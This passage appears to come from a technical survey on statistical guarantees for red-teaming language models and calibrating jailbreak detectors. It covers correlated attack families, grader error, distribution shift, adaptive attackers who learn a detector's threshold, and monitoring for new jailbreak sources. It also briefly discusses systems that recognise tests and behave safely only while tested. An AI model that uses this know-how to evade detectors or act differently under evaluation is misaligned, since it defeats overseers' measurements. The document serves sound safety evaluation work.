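Betting lets the developer move down the table after each failure, which the fixed design does not allow. A system with a true failure rate of 1% will eventually pass, after about 120 attacks on average, whereas it passes a fixed test of 124 attacks 87% of the time. But a developer with only 60 attacks cannot succeed with this bet. Betting on a failure rate of zero reaches the limit after 59 safe responses, the same number as a fixed test that allows no failures, but a single failure reduces the wealth to zero.

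A confidence sequence, which gives an interval that stays valid after every observation, can require far more attacks if it uses a general-purpose formula. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple version that divides δ among all possible stopping times. Its margin is 32 percentage points at 60 attacks, and reducing that to five points takes about 4,200 attacks.

If the developer can set a maximum number of attacks, Koning and van Meer show how to stop early without losing any of the fixed test's power. After each result, the developer calculates the probability that the fixed test will end in a pass if the failure rate is exactly 5%. Suppose the test passes if 153 attacks produce at most three failures. At the fourth failure the probability of a pass is zero, so the developer can stop at once. The probability reaches 100% only when the remaining attacks could no longer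 cause a fourth failure. With no failures so far, this happens after 150 attacks.

An older rule stops sooner but allows a slightly higher error probability. If the developer declares a pass once the probability that the full test would end in a pass exceeds 90%, the chance of passing a bad system is at most 5%/0.9, or 5.6%. A system with no failures would then pass after 118 attacks instead of 150. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) bases a general method on the same kind of prediction and reports near-optimal power.

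## Counting independent attacks and grading them correctly

Most of the bounds so far assume that each attack is an independent trial and is graded correctly. Real test sets often violate both assumptions. Sixty attacks may be ten variations on each of six ideas, and an automatic grader may miss some failures. Either problem can make the stated bound too low.

### Attacks that come in families

An evaluation might use 60 attacks, ten from each of six families, with a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of any two attacks from the same family. If the overall attack success rate is 5% and ρ = 0.1, one successful attack raises the chance that another from its family succeeds to 14.5%. If ρ = 0.5, the chance rises to 52.5%.

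Survey statisticians express the cost of such correlation as a design effect. For families of m attacks each, correlation multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

so n attacks carry about as much information as n/DEFF independent ones. With ten attacks per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 60 attacks are worth about 32. At ρ = 0.5 it is 5.5, and they are worth about 11.

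Writing more attacks in the same families soon stops helping. However many attacks they contain, six families count as at most 6/ρ independent attacks, which is 60 at ρ = 0.1 and 12 at ρ = 0.5. Sixty attacks spread over 30 families of two would count as about 55 at ρ = 0.1. Attacks written by a language model need particular care. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, warns that a bank of 10,000 synthetic test items may be much less diverse than its size suggests, because the items cluster around a few templates.

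Kaur defines m as the mean family size, which is correct only if all families are the same size. If one family has 35 attacks and five others have five each, the mean family size is 10, but the family size averaged over attacks is 22.5. The formula should use 22.5, and at ρ = 0.1 the 60 attacks are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

### Modelling the families directly

The design effect describes a variance, but the bound after a test with no failures depends on the probability of that result. Kaur therefore advises against putting the adjusted count into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model such as the beta-binomial instead.

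In this model, each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The overall failure rate is p = a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that a system withstands all m attacks from one family is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j = 0, …, m − 1. For six families, the developer raises this product to the sixth power and solves for the value of p that makes the result equal δ. The table gives the 95% bounds after 60 attacks with no failures.

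| Correlation within families (ρ) | Equivalent independent attacks | Bound from the adjusted count | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 39% |

The beta-binomial bounds are lower, but they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If some families never work and all the others work equally often, the bound at ρ = 0.5 rises from 16% to 24%.

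The larger difficulty is that a clean test gives no information about ρ. The developer has to estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a high value. Without any assumption about ρ, only the number of families counts. Six families without a failure then give an upper bound of 39%, and a claim of "below 5%" requires 59 such families, though one attack from each is enough.

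### Thresholds for a family the developer has not seen

Conformal methods have the same limit. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) separate predicting a new case from a known group and predicting a case from a new group, which ordinary conformal prediction treats as one task. For a known attack family, the developer can calibrate on that family's attacks, but ten attacks support a tolerance no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%.

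For a new family, the 60 attacks and the next one are not exchangeable, because the 60 contain siblings and the next attack has none among them. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, by Lee, Barber and Willett, replaces exchangeability with a hierarchical version. The families must be exchangeable with one another, and so must the attacks within each family. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every family the same total weight. For a detector, let mₖ(t) be the share of family k that scores below t. With K families, the developer chooses the highest threshold t for which

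(m₁(t) + … + m_K(t) + 1) / (K + 1) ≤ ε.

This is the formula for graded harm with families in place of attacks. The extra 1 allows for the detector missing all of the next family. With six families, it makes the left side at least 1/7, or 14.3%, so the developer cannot promise a lower bound than that.

A better formula would not remove this limit. Suppose there are seven exchangeable attack families, and one is so well disguised that all its attacks score below every attack in the other six. There is a 1 in 7 chance that this is the family the developer has not seen. In that case, any threshold set at a score from the other six would miss every attack in it.

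At a tolerance of 20%, the shares of attacks missed in each of six families can add up to at most 0.4. With ten attacks per family, that allows four misses, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 60 scores. The ordinary rule would have chosen the twelfth-lowest. A tolerance of 5% requires at least 19 families, and with exactly 19 the detector must catch every calibration attack.

Dunn and colleagues had proposed several other methods:

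- Subsampling once keeps one random attack from each family and applies the ordinary conformal rule to those. The guarantee is exact, but the threshold depends heavily on which attacks the developer happens to draw.
- Repeated subsampling averages the p-values from many such draws. Dunn and colleagues proved a limit of 2ε on the error rate. Lee, Barber and Willett lowered it to ε by showing that the method amounts to hierarchical conformal prediction on resampled data.
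- CDF pooling averages the families' score distributions without the extra 1. Its original guarantee held only as the number of families grew. Lee, Barber and Willett proved a finite limit of ε + (1 − ε)/(K + 1), which is 18.6% for six families at a setting of 5%.
- Double conformal applies the conformal rule within families and then across them, using half the tolerance each time. At 5% it would need 39 families of 39 attacks.

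Lee, Barber and Willett compared most of these methods in simulations with a target error rate of 20%. With ten calibration groups of two observations, the average error rate was 14.5% for their method, 18.2% for subsampling once, 10.6% for double conformal and 23.4%, above the target, for CDF pooling. An evaluator with only a few attack families therefore has to choose between a cautious threshold and an unstable one. With 50 groups of five, the error rates were closer to the target, at 18.7% for their method and 20.5% for CDF pooling.

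A few attacks from the new family make a lower tolerance possible. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) treats the new family as if it will grow to the size of a randomly chosen known family, and removes that known family from the calibration data. Only the attacks still unseen in the new family are then counted as possibly all missed. By the paper's formula, six known families of ten attacks each and four attacks from the new family support a tolerance of 12.5%, and eight attacks support 5.6%. This requires the stronger assumption that attacks within a family are independent draws and that a family's size is unrelated to how hard its attacks are to detect.

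### Leaving out whole families

A developer who trains the detector on the same attacks should hold out whole families for testing, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising a template from its training data. With six families, leave-one-family-out validation trains the detector on five and tests it on the sixth, repeating this so that each family is held out once.

Leaving out a whole family of attacks at a time can give a very different result from ordinary leave-one-out validation. A detector might catch 58 of 60 attacks when they are new variations on tricks in its training data, but only 41 when the tricks themselves are new. If the six families contribute 10, 10, 9, 9, 3 and 0 to that 41, the developer should report these counts as well as the average, because the average hides the two families that the detector mostly missed.

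To turn these scores into a guarantee, the developer can use the K-fold procedure for graded harm with one family per fold. If the families are equally large, the proof still applies, because it requires only that the folds be exchangeable. With six folds, the lowest possible tolerance is still 1/7.

The developer has to judge which attacks belong to the same family before seeing the results. This takes judgement because two attacks may share an author but not a technique, or a technique but not an author. Splitting one real family into three makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so when it is unclear whether two attacks are independent, it is safer to put them in the same family.

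### Prompts, responses and campaigns

Several responses sampled from one prompt form the smallest kind of family. Five responses to each of 60 prompts give 300 verdicts but only 60 independent prompts, and each count is the sample size for a different failure rate.

Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating these as four failures in 328 trials gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, that number is between 4 and 20, and the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would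 mix prompts with responses and give the lowest rate in that range. On one flagged prompt in the card, about half the responses failed, which is an example of correlation within a prompt.

The share of prompts that elicit at least one harmful response rises with the number of responses sampled per prompt. According to the Stanford chapter, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of a set of harmful requests, using no jailbreak and a setting that makes a model's output very random. Llama 2 7B Chat complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

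An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the reply to the last. If the red-teamer starts from a bad idea, all the prompts may fail for the same reason. Kaur requires a second trial to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information, so two testers who compare notes have not run two trials. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the likelihood-ratio calculation in the system's favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

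If six testers each run one campaign of ten adapted prompts, that counts as six trials. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 39%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 campaigns with no successes. That is a lot of work, but it bounds the success rate of a persistent attacker, about which 59 failed single prompts provide little evidence.

### How many responses until the first failure

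When failures are rare, the number of responses it takes to get an unsafe one from a prompt can be more informative than a failure rate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) calls this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. The paper's method predicts a lower bound on T for each new prompt, so that at most a share ε of prompts fail sooner than predicted. The responses to one prompt may depend on one another, as in a jailbreak conversation, but the prompts must be independent draws.

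The obstacle is what medical statisticians call censoring. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, researchers know only that the patient's survival time is longer than the trial. Likewise, if all 100 responses to a prompt are safe, we know only that T is above 100.

The method first trains a model to predict how soon each prompt will fail. It then uses separate calibration prompts to adjust the predictions:

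1. For each calibration prompt, use the model to choose a number of responses that would probably be enough to test the bound, up to a fixed cap.
2. Decide at random whether to sample that many responses or none at all.
3. Give each sampled prompt a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so that a prompt with one chance in four counts four times.
4. Choose the highest bounds for which the weighted share of prompts that fail too soon is at most ε, and for which the same is true of all lower bounds.

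Large weights make the estimate erratic, so Davidov and colleagues choose the selection chances that minimise the average weight for a given expected number of responses. Each prompt's chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses it needs, up to a maximum of 100%. A prompt that needs 400 responses gets half the chance of one that needs 100. The developer must fix the chances before sampling and cannot keep sampling a prompt because it looks close to failing.

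In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence openings, and a classifier marked toxic completions. The target was for 90% of prompts to last at least as long as predicted. The optimised method stayed close to 90% at every budget. A version that ignored the prompt when allocating responses gave erratic and invalid bounds at small budgets, and the uncalibrated model's bounds were too cautious.

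The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of prompts that fail too soon is at most

ε + √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. Even if every weight is 1, the extra term is 59 percentage points for 60 prompts at δ = 5%, and reducing it to five points takes about 8,400 prompts. With the 20,000 or so calibration prompts in the experiment and a largest weight of 10, it would still be 18 points. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so a developer cannot pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% of those to hold.

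With 60 prompts, a simpler test gives a usable bound. The developer samples 100 responses to each prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if any response is unsafe. If no prompt fails, then with 95% confidence at most 4.9% of prompts from the same population would produce an unsafe response within 100 tries. The test takes 6,000 responses and needs no prediction model, but it gives one bound for the whole population instead of one for each prompt.

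### Extrapolating to more attempts

Attackers may try more often than a tester can afford to. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a method called SABER that predicts how many harmful requests will succeed at least once in N attempts, using data from a smaller number n. It assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts, the prediction is

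S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3, the predicted share within 1,000 attempts is 80%. A small α means many requests have success rates close to zero, so the remaining ones take many more attempts to succeed.

SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which extrapolates from each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. With only 40 requests, SABER's average error across the tested settings was 2.9 points. The experiments also showed that comparing attacks on one attempt per request can be misleading. Against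 GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to spelling and capitals succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

These are good forecasts, but they carry no finite-sample guarantee. The error bars rely on a normal approximation for α and assume the observed S(n) is exact. The model also fails when no attack has succeeded yet, which is the case that matters most for a safety claim. The best-fitting beta distribution then puts every success rate at zero, so the forecast is that no attack will ever succeed.

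### Graders that miss failures

A failure rate also depends on whoever decides what failed. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the evaluator's criterion for success from the judge, human or automatic, that stands in for it. If the judge flags a share TPR of true failures and a share FPR of safe replies, the expected observed rate is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and flags nothing in 60 attacks. The exact bound of 4.9% then applies to the rate of caught failures, 0.8p, so the bound on the true failure rate p is 6.1%, and a claim of "below 5%" takes 74 clean attacks instead of 59. False flags are easier to deal with than missed failures, because someone can read the few flagged replies and discard the mistakes, while finding missed failures means reading the replies that the grader passed.

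The 6.1% bound also requires the developer to know the catch rate. If the 80% estimate comes from the grader catching 16 of 20 known failures, the true rate could be much lower. If the developer gives half of δ to each uncertainty, they can be confident only that the grader catches at least 56% of failures, and the bound on p rises to 10.6%. With 60 attacks, it is usually better for people to read every reply.

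A grader's catch rate on one kind of attack may not hold for another. The Stanford chapter gives the example of attacks that append strings of odd characters, which can produce confused replies that a grader wrongly flags, while persuasion produces fluent harmful text that the grader recognises. Grader errors therefore also cluster by attack family, and 20 known failures from one family may be of little use for estimating the catch rate on the rest.

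Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of grader matters in Garak, a widely used open-source tool that attacks a model automatically and reports success rates. They kept the attacks and replies fixed and compared Garak's own graders, most of which look for keywords or patterns, with a language model grading the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one.

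A second language model then served as a reference. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's graders agreed with it 72% of the time and the first language model 89%, although Garak's graders did better in four categories. A majority vote of three language models reached 88%, slightly below the best single model. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the reference on 93%. The evidence that graders disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence about which grader is right. The study's margin of up to 33 percentage points either way is the share of replies on which two graders disagreed, so a score would move that far only if every disagreement went in the same direction. Even so, a grader that is wrong on 11% of replies cannot by itself show whether a failure rate is below 5%.

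### Combining a few human verdicts with many automatic ones

When automatic verdicts are plentiful, a small set of human verdicts can correct them. Prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate computed from the automatic grader's verdicts on all N replies, then adds the average difference (human minus automatic) on the n replies that people also graded. If those n replies are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is inaccurate. A more accurate grader makes the differences smaller, which narrows the confidence interval.

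The usual interval is not exact in small samples, because its margin relies on a normal approximation and the observed variance of the differences between the grader's labels and those of human reviewers. Suppose the grader flags 3% of 6,000 replies and agrees with the reviewers on all 60 replies they read. The observed variance of the differences is then zero, and the upper 95% limit is 3.4%. But if the grader missed failures in another 4% of replies, a random sample of 60 would include none of them 8.6% of the time.

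Adding two binomial bounds, one on the share of replies the grader flags and one on the share that are failures it misses, gives an exact bound. With half of δ for each, the total is 9.4%. If two of the 60 replies were failures, the human verdicts alone would give 10.1%, so the 6,000 automatic verdicts hardly improve the proved bound.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use human verdicts to estimate the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), then test whether the system's failure rate is below a tolerance. In their experiments this method was less powerful than prediction-powered inference, but it shows the developer how the grader errs. They say the error control holds in finite samples, but their pass threshold relies on a normal approximation with estimated variances. Suppose a system has a failure rate of exactly 5%, and the grader catches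 80% of failures and never flags a safe reply. With 60 human verdicts, there is about a 50% chance that the sample includes at least one failure and the grader catches every failure in it. The estimated TPR is then 100% and the estimated FPR is zero, and with 10,000 automatic verdicts the test almost always wrongly certifies the system as below 5%. The paper's illustrative case is much more favourable because it uses 100 human verdicts and a tolerance of 25%, so a borderline system provides about 25 failures for estimating the TPR.

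## When future attacks differ from the tested ones

Every bound so far describes attacks from the population the developer sampled. A conformal threshold requires the calibration attacks and the next attack to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. One way to check this is to shuffle the next attack in with the 60 calibration attacks and ask whether anyone could pick it out more often than by chance. If its date, technique or author's knowledge of the detector reveals which one it is, the attacks are not exchangeable.

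### Drawing attackers at random

Zhang and colleagues, whose guard ends suspicious conversations, suggest that a developer could hire randomly chosen red teams. The guarantee would then cover the next team drawn from the same pool. It would cover real attackers only if they came from that pool too, which a developer can seldom arrange. A system that only a company's 5,000 employees can use comes close to meeting this condition. The developer could pick 60 employees at random and ask each for one attack. The guard's threshold would then limit how often a randomly chosen employee would get through, provided that employees with a real motive try no harder than those who were asked.

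For a public system, the nearest equivalent is a random sample of traffic. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, reviewers have to read about 60,000 messages to find 60 attacks. Collecting attacks from the detector's own alarms requires far less reading, but every attack found this way scored at or above the current threshold. The third-lowest score is therefore also at or above that threshold, so recalibrating on these attacks cannot lower it.

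Random drawing also covers only an attacker's first attempt. To cover attackers who retry up to 20 times, the developer has to let each calibration attacker do the same and treat all of that attacker's attempts as one attack, with the lowest score among them.

### New techniques

If a share π of future attacks is of a new kind, and the detector misses a share m of those, the overall miss rate is

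(1 − π)ε + πm.

If 10% of attacks are of a new kind that the detector always misses, a 5% miss rate on known attacks becomes an overall rate of 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The 4.9% bound from 60 clean tests would likewise rise to 14.4%. A stricter threshold cannot bring the overall rate back to 5%, because catching every known attack would still leave a miss rate of 10%. If only 2% of attacks were new, the developer would have to hold the miss rate on known attacks to 3.1% to keep the overall rate at 5%. With 60 attacks, that means using the lowest score as the threshold instead of the third-lowest.

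A detector may catch some techniques it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their guard on ten of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three, repeating this with each of their underlying classifiers. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example with the classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2. This was a fairly mild test, because the same language model carried out all 13 strategies and nobody designed the three new ones to defeat this guard.

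Detection can worsen more when attacks change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Part of the timeline is simulated, because the researchers drew some of each day's jailbreaks from an archived website in proportion to users' votes. The attacks are also old, so detection may decline at a different rate for current systems.

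### Attackers who learn the threshold

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. If attackers do know about it and try to evade it, the calibration data influence future attacks. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this case, called feedback covariate shift, from ordinary covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes independently of the calibration data.

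The miss rate can rise sharply when attackers copy an attack that worked. Suppose the threshold is 0.22 and someone finds a wording that escapes detection with a score of 0.21, then posts it online. If half of all later attacks copy it and the rest are like the calibration attacks, the miss rate rises from 5% to 52.5%. The wording may have been so rare before calibration that a random sample of 60 would almost certainly not have included it.

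### Unrepresentative tests and systems that recognise them

A test set can differ from real use from the start. Kaur gives an extreme case in which a system fails only on one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test set but makes up nearly all inputs in deployment. The system can then pass every test and fail almost every time in use.

The gap in textual similarity that Kaur found between two public benchmarks and real user queries is hard to interpret, because part of it may reflect the variety of the real queries. They cover so many subjects that two chosen at random may have little in common. The two benchmarks are also about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020) on measures of distance between whole distributions. A developer should therefore not assume that a threshold calibrated on one attack benchmark will work on another.

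Even perfectly representative attacks can give misleading results if the system detects that it is being tested. If a system detects nine tests in ten and always behaves safely on those, its failure rate in testing is a tenth of its rate in deployment. Sixty tests without a failure then give an upper bound of 49% on the deployment rate. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because a system that detects every test will pass any number of them. Kaur adds that if the system switches to one cautious policy whenever an input looks like a test, combining different kinds of tests helps little, because they all measure that policy.

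### A bound on the loss

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much a conformal guarantee can lose. Imagine swapping calibration attack i with the next attack. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after the swap. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The developer gives each calibration attack a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed before seeing the data. The probability of missing the next attack is then at most

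ε + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The threshold is the highest one at which 1 plus the total weight of the missed calibration attacks is at most ε(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ). Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary conformal rule.

For independent attacks, dᵢ is at most 2D − D², where D is the distance between the distributions of attack i and the next attack. If 10% of future attacks are of an entirely new kind, D is 0.1, and with 60 equally weighted attacks the limit on the miss rate is 5% + 18.7% = 23.7%. The actual worst case is close to 14.5%. When all the calibration attacks come from one population, a simpler argument gives a limit of ε + D, or 15%. The threshold does not depend on the next attack, so changing that attack's distribution can change its chance of getting through by at most D. The general bound is more useful when the calibration attacks come from different periods,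 because the developer can then give less weight to the older ones.

Suppose attackers abandoned all their old techniques while the 60 attacks were being collected, so that only the latest 30 resemble future ones. The table shows how much the miss rate could rise under the bound.

| Weights | Largest rise in the miss rate |
|---|---|
| All 60 attacks count equally | 49 percentage points |
| Each attack counts 4.7% less than the next newer one | 18 points |
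| Only the latest 30 count | 0 points |

Discarding old attacks works best if the developer knows when the change happened, while gradually reducing the weights of older attacks offers some protection if that time is unknown. With so few attacks, the weights can hardly fall any faster than they do in the table, because at a 5% tolerance the detector has to raise an alarm on everything if the weights add up to less than 19.

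Barber and colleagues tested gradually declining weights on 3,444 readings from the Australian electricity market. Ordinary conformal intervals, which should have contained the true value 90% of the time, did so 85.2% of the time. Weighting each reading 1% less than the next newer one raised this to 89.0%. With enough readings, those weights add up to about 99, a total that is out of reach with only 60 attacks.

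The developer needs the distances to calculate the bound, but can't determine them from 60 attacks. A classifier can show that a distance is large. If it tells old attacks from recent ones with 75% accuracy on held-out examples, half of each kind, the distance D is at least about 0.5. But a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't prove that D is small, since a better one might succeed. Barber and colleagues say that rough knowledge, such as that recent data are more relevant, is likely to be enough to choose good weights. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give the developer a miss rate to quote. Their sharper version of the bound compares the distributions of scores instead of the distributions of attacks. Attacks in a new language therefore don't weaken the bound if the detector scores them like the old ones.

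Including irrelevant attacks in the calibration set does much less harm than leaving out relevant ones. Suppose ε is 5% and attacks are independent. If 10% of the calibration attacks are of the wrong kind, whatever that kind is, and the rest match future attacks, Barber and colleagues show that the miss rate is at most ε/(1 − 0.1), or 5.6%. Leaving out a kind that makes up 10% of future attacks can raise the miss rate to 14.5%. A developer who is unsure whether attackers will use a technique should therefore include it in the calibration set.

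### Reweighting known attacks

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the full guarantee when the developer knows exactly how the mix of inputs will change. Each input x gets a weight w(x), its probability in future use divided by its probability in the calibration population. For a new input x, the threshold is the highest one at which

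(total weight of missed calibration attacks + w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration attacks + w(x)) ≤ ε.

Suppose a third of attacks in the calibration population are encoded prompts and the rest use role-play, but each kind will make up half of future attacks. Each encoded prompt then gets a weight of 1.5 and each role-play prompt 0.75. If the 60 calibration attacks contain 20 encoded and 40 role-play prompts, their weights add up to 60. At a 5% tolerance, the threshold for a new encoded prompt may miss calibration attacks with a total weight of up to 1.575, which allows one encoded prompt or two role-play prompts. For a new role-play prompt, the limit is 2.29, which allows one of each or three role-play prompts.

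The method becomes strict when a rare kind of attack becomes common. If encoded prompts make up only one in 30 calibration attacks but half of future ones, each gets a weight of 15. A new encoded prompt then contributes 15 of the total weight of 75, or 20%, so the detector has to raise an alarm on every encoded prompt. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about eight for the 60 calibration attacks here.

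If a technique is absent from the calibration population, the ratio is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The weights only change how much each of the 60 known attacks counts, so no choice of weights can show how the detector would score a technique that none of those attacks uses.

The theorem also requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. For a failure rate, this means the system must respond to a given attack in deployment as it did in the test. A system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them violates this condition.

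Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of test cases. Weighting with the true ratio raised this to 90.8%. When they instead estimated the ratio with a classifier trained to tell calibration inputs from test inputs, the result was 91.0%.

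A detector's developer would need a sample of recent confirmed attacks to train such a classifier, and with enough of them could calibrate on those directly. Weighting is more useful when recent attacks are too few for that but still show which known kinds have become more common. Barber and colleagues point out that if no shift has occurred, their fixed weights keep the exact guarantee, while weights estimated from data can lose it.

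### The objection from adaptive attackers

These guarantees treat future attacks as draws from some distribution, but a determined attacker studies the detector, finds one input that it misses and uses that input every time. The miss rate for this attacker is 100%, whatever the calibration showed. A critic could conclude that a guarantee based on exchangeability is useless against the attackers who matter most.

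The critic is right about any claim that covers all possible attackers. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the next case comes from a distribution unlike that of the calibration data. But many attackers copy others. Piet and colleagues studied general-purpose jailbreaks, which people share and combine with any harmful request, and found that these changed slowly enough for a regularly retrained detector to keep up. Bad results also carry over to adaptive attackers, because they can always use a known attack. If a detector misses 30% of known attacks, an attacker who can also invent new ones will succeed at least as often.

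### Calibrating on the worst case

Within a stated set of attacks, the developer need not assume that attackers choose at random. For example, a program could write 100 versions of each of the 60 calibration attacks. The developer gives each attack the lowest score of any version that still works, and sets the threshold at the third-lowest of the 60 scores. For a new attack treated in the same way, the chance that any of its 100 versions gets through is at most 3/61, or 4.9%. Knowing the threshold doesn't help an attacker choose among the versions, because the developer has already assumed the best choice. The attacker could still do better by writing 1,000 versions, using a better program or picking a harmful goal for which the scores tend to be low.

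A similar approach covers attackers who can choose among listed attack families. The developer collects 59 independent attacks from each family and sets the threshold at the lowest score across all families. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is then at most 5% in every listed family, even if the attacker knows which one works best. Adding families does not lower the confidence, because a threshold low enough for the hardest family is low enough for the others, and the 59 attacks from that family are enough to support the claim.

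In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) study attackers who make small changes to a classifier's inputs. They also apply such changes to the calibration data. Stronger attacks during calibration make the classifier's prediction sets larger and more likely to contain the right answer. If calibration and test attacks have the same strength, the data are exchangeable again.

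The developer rarely knows how strong future attacks will be, so Qian and Xing aim for a band around the target, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. Their theorem describes a range of attack strengths for which the result stays within the band. Stronger calibration attacks move this range upwards without widening it, so preparing for strong attacks can make the prediction sets larger than necessary when attacks are weak. Training the model on attacked inputs helps by making the sets smaller.

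These results help a developer choose a calibration attack but do not give a guarantee for 60 prompts. The theorems assume small changes and leave out higher-order terms. They also depend on quantities the developer would have to estimate, such as how sharply the model's output changes with its input. For text, the developer would first have to define what counts as a small change.

### Noticing new attacks and recalibrating

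Monitoring can shorten the time during which a new technique goes unnoticed. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of attack prompts comes from any known source, meaning a known attack method applied to a particular model. Their detector, Persist-3, works in four steps:

1. For each prompt, measure how far the model's internal representation lies from the typical representation for each known source.
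2. Convert each distance into a conformal p-value, using calibration prompts from that source. A small p-value means that the prompt is unusual for the source.
3. For each source, average −log p over the last ten prompts, and keep the lowest of these averages.
4. Raise an alarm if this lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row.

Because the detector keeps the lowest average, it raises an alarm only when there is evidence against every known source. A switch from one known method to another should therefore not cause a lasting alarm, although a window containing prompts from both can cause a brief one.

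Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods and four open models, holding out one method at a time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, and an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the new method was from its nearest known neighbour (correlation 0.98 across the 11 methods), so the monitor is likely to miss new methods that resemble known ones.

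The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B to see what the monitors would add to two existing guardrails. The guardrails alone blocked 39.7% and 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding a monitor raised these figures by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, assuming that stricter review stops every attack sent to it. The monitors sent an extra 8% to 16% of prompts to review.

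These results apply to streams made up entirely of attacks. A harmless message also matches no known attack source, so in deployment the monitor would need another system to pick out suspicious messages first. The proved bounds are weak for small calibration sets. With ten known sources and 60 calibration prompts for each, a threshold high enough for the theorem to limit false alarms to 1% at a given moment leaves no useful lower bound on the chance of detection.

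After noticing a change, the developer can retrain the detector. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week, using its own predictions as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label all the earlier data each week. The method fails for completely new attacks, because the detector labels the ones it misses as harmless and is then retrained on those wrong labels.

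To find such attacks, they separate the suspected jailbreak from its harmful request, attach it to other harmful questions and check whether a language model answers them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks. The retrained detector missed far fewer, but this method caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector did not. Because the method does not rely on the detector's score, it can also find attacks that score below the current threshold, for use in calibration.

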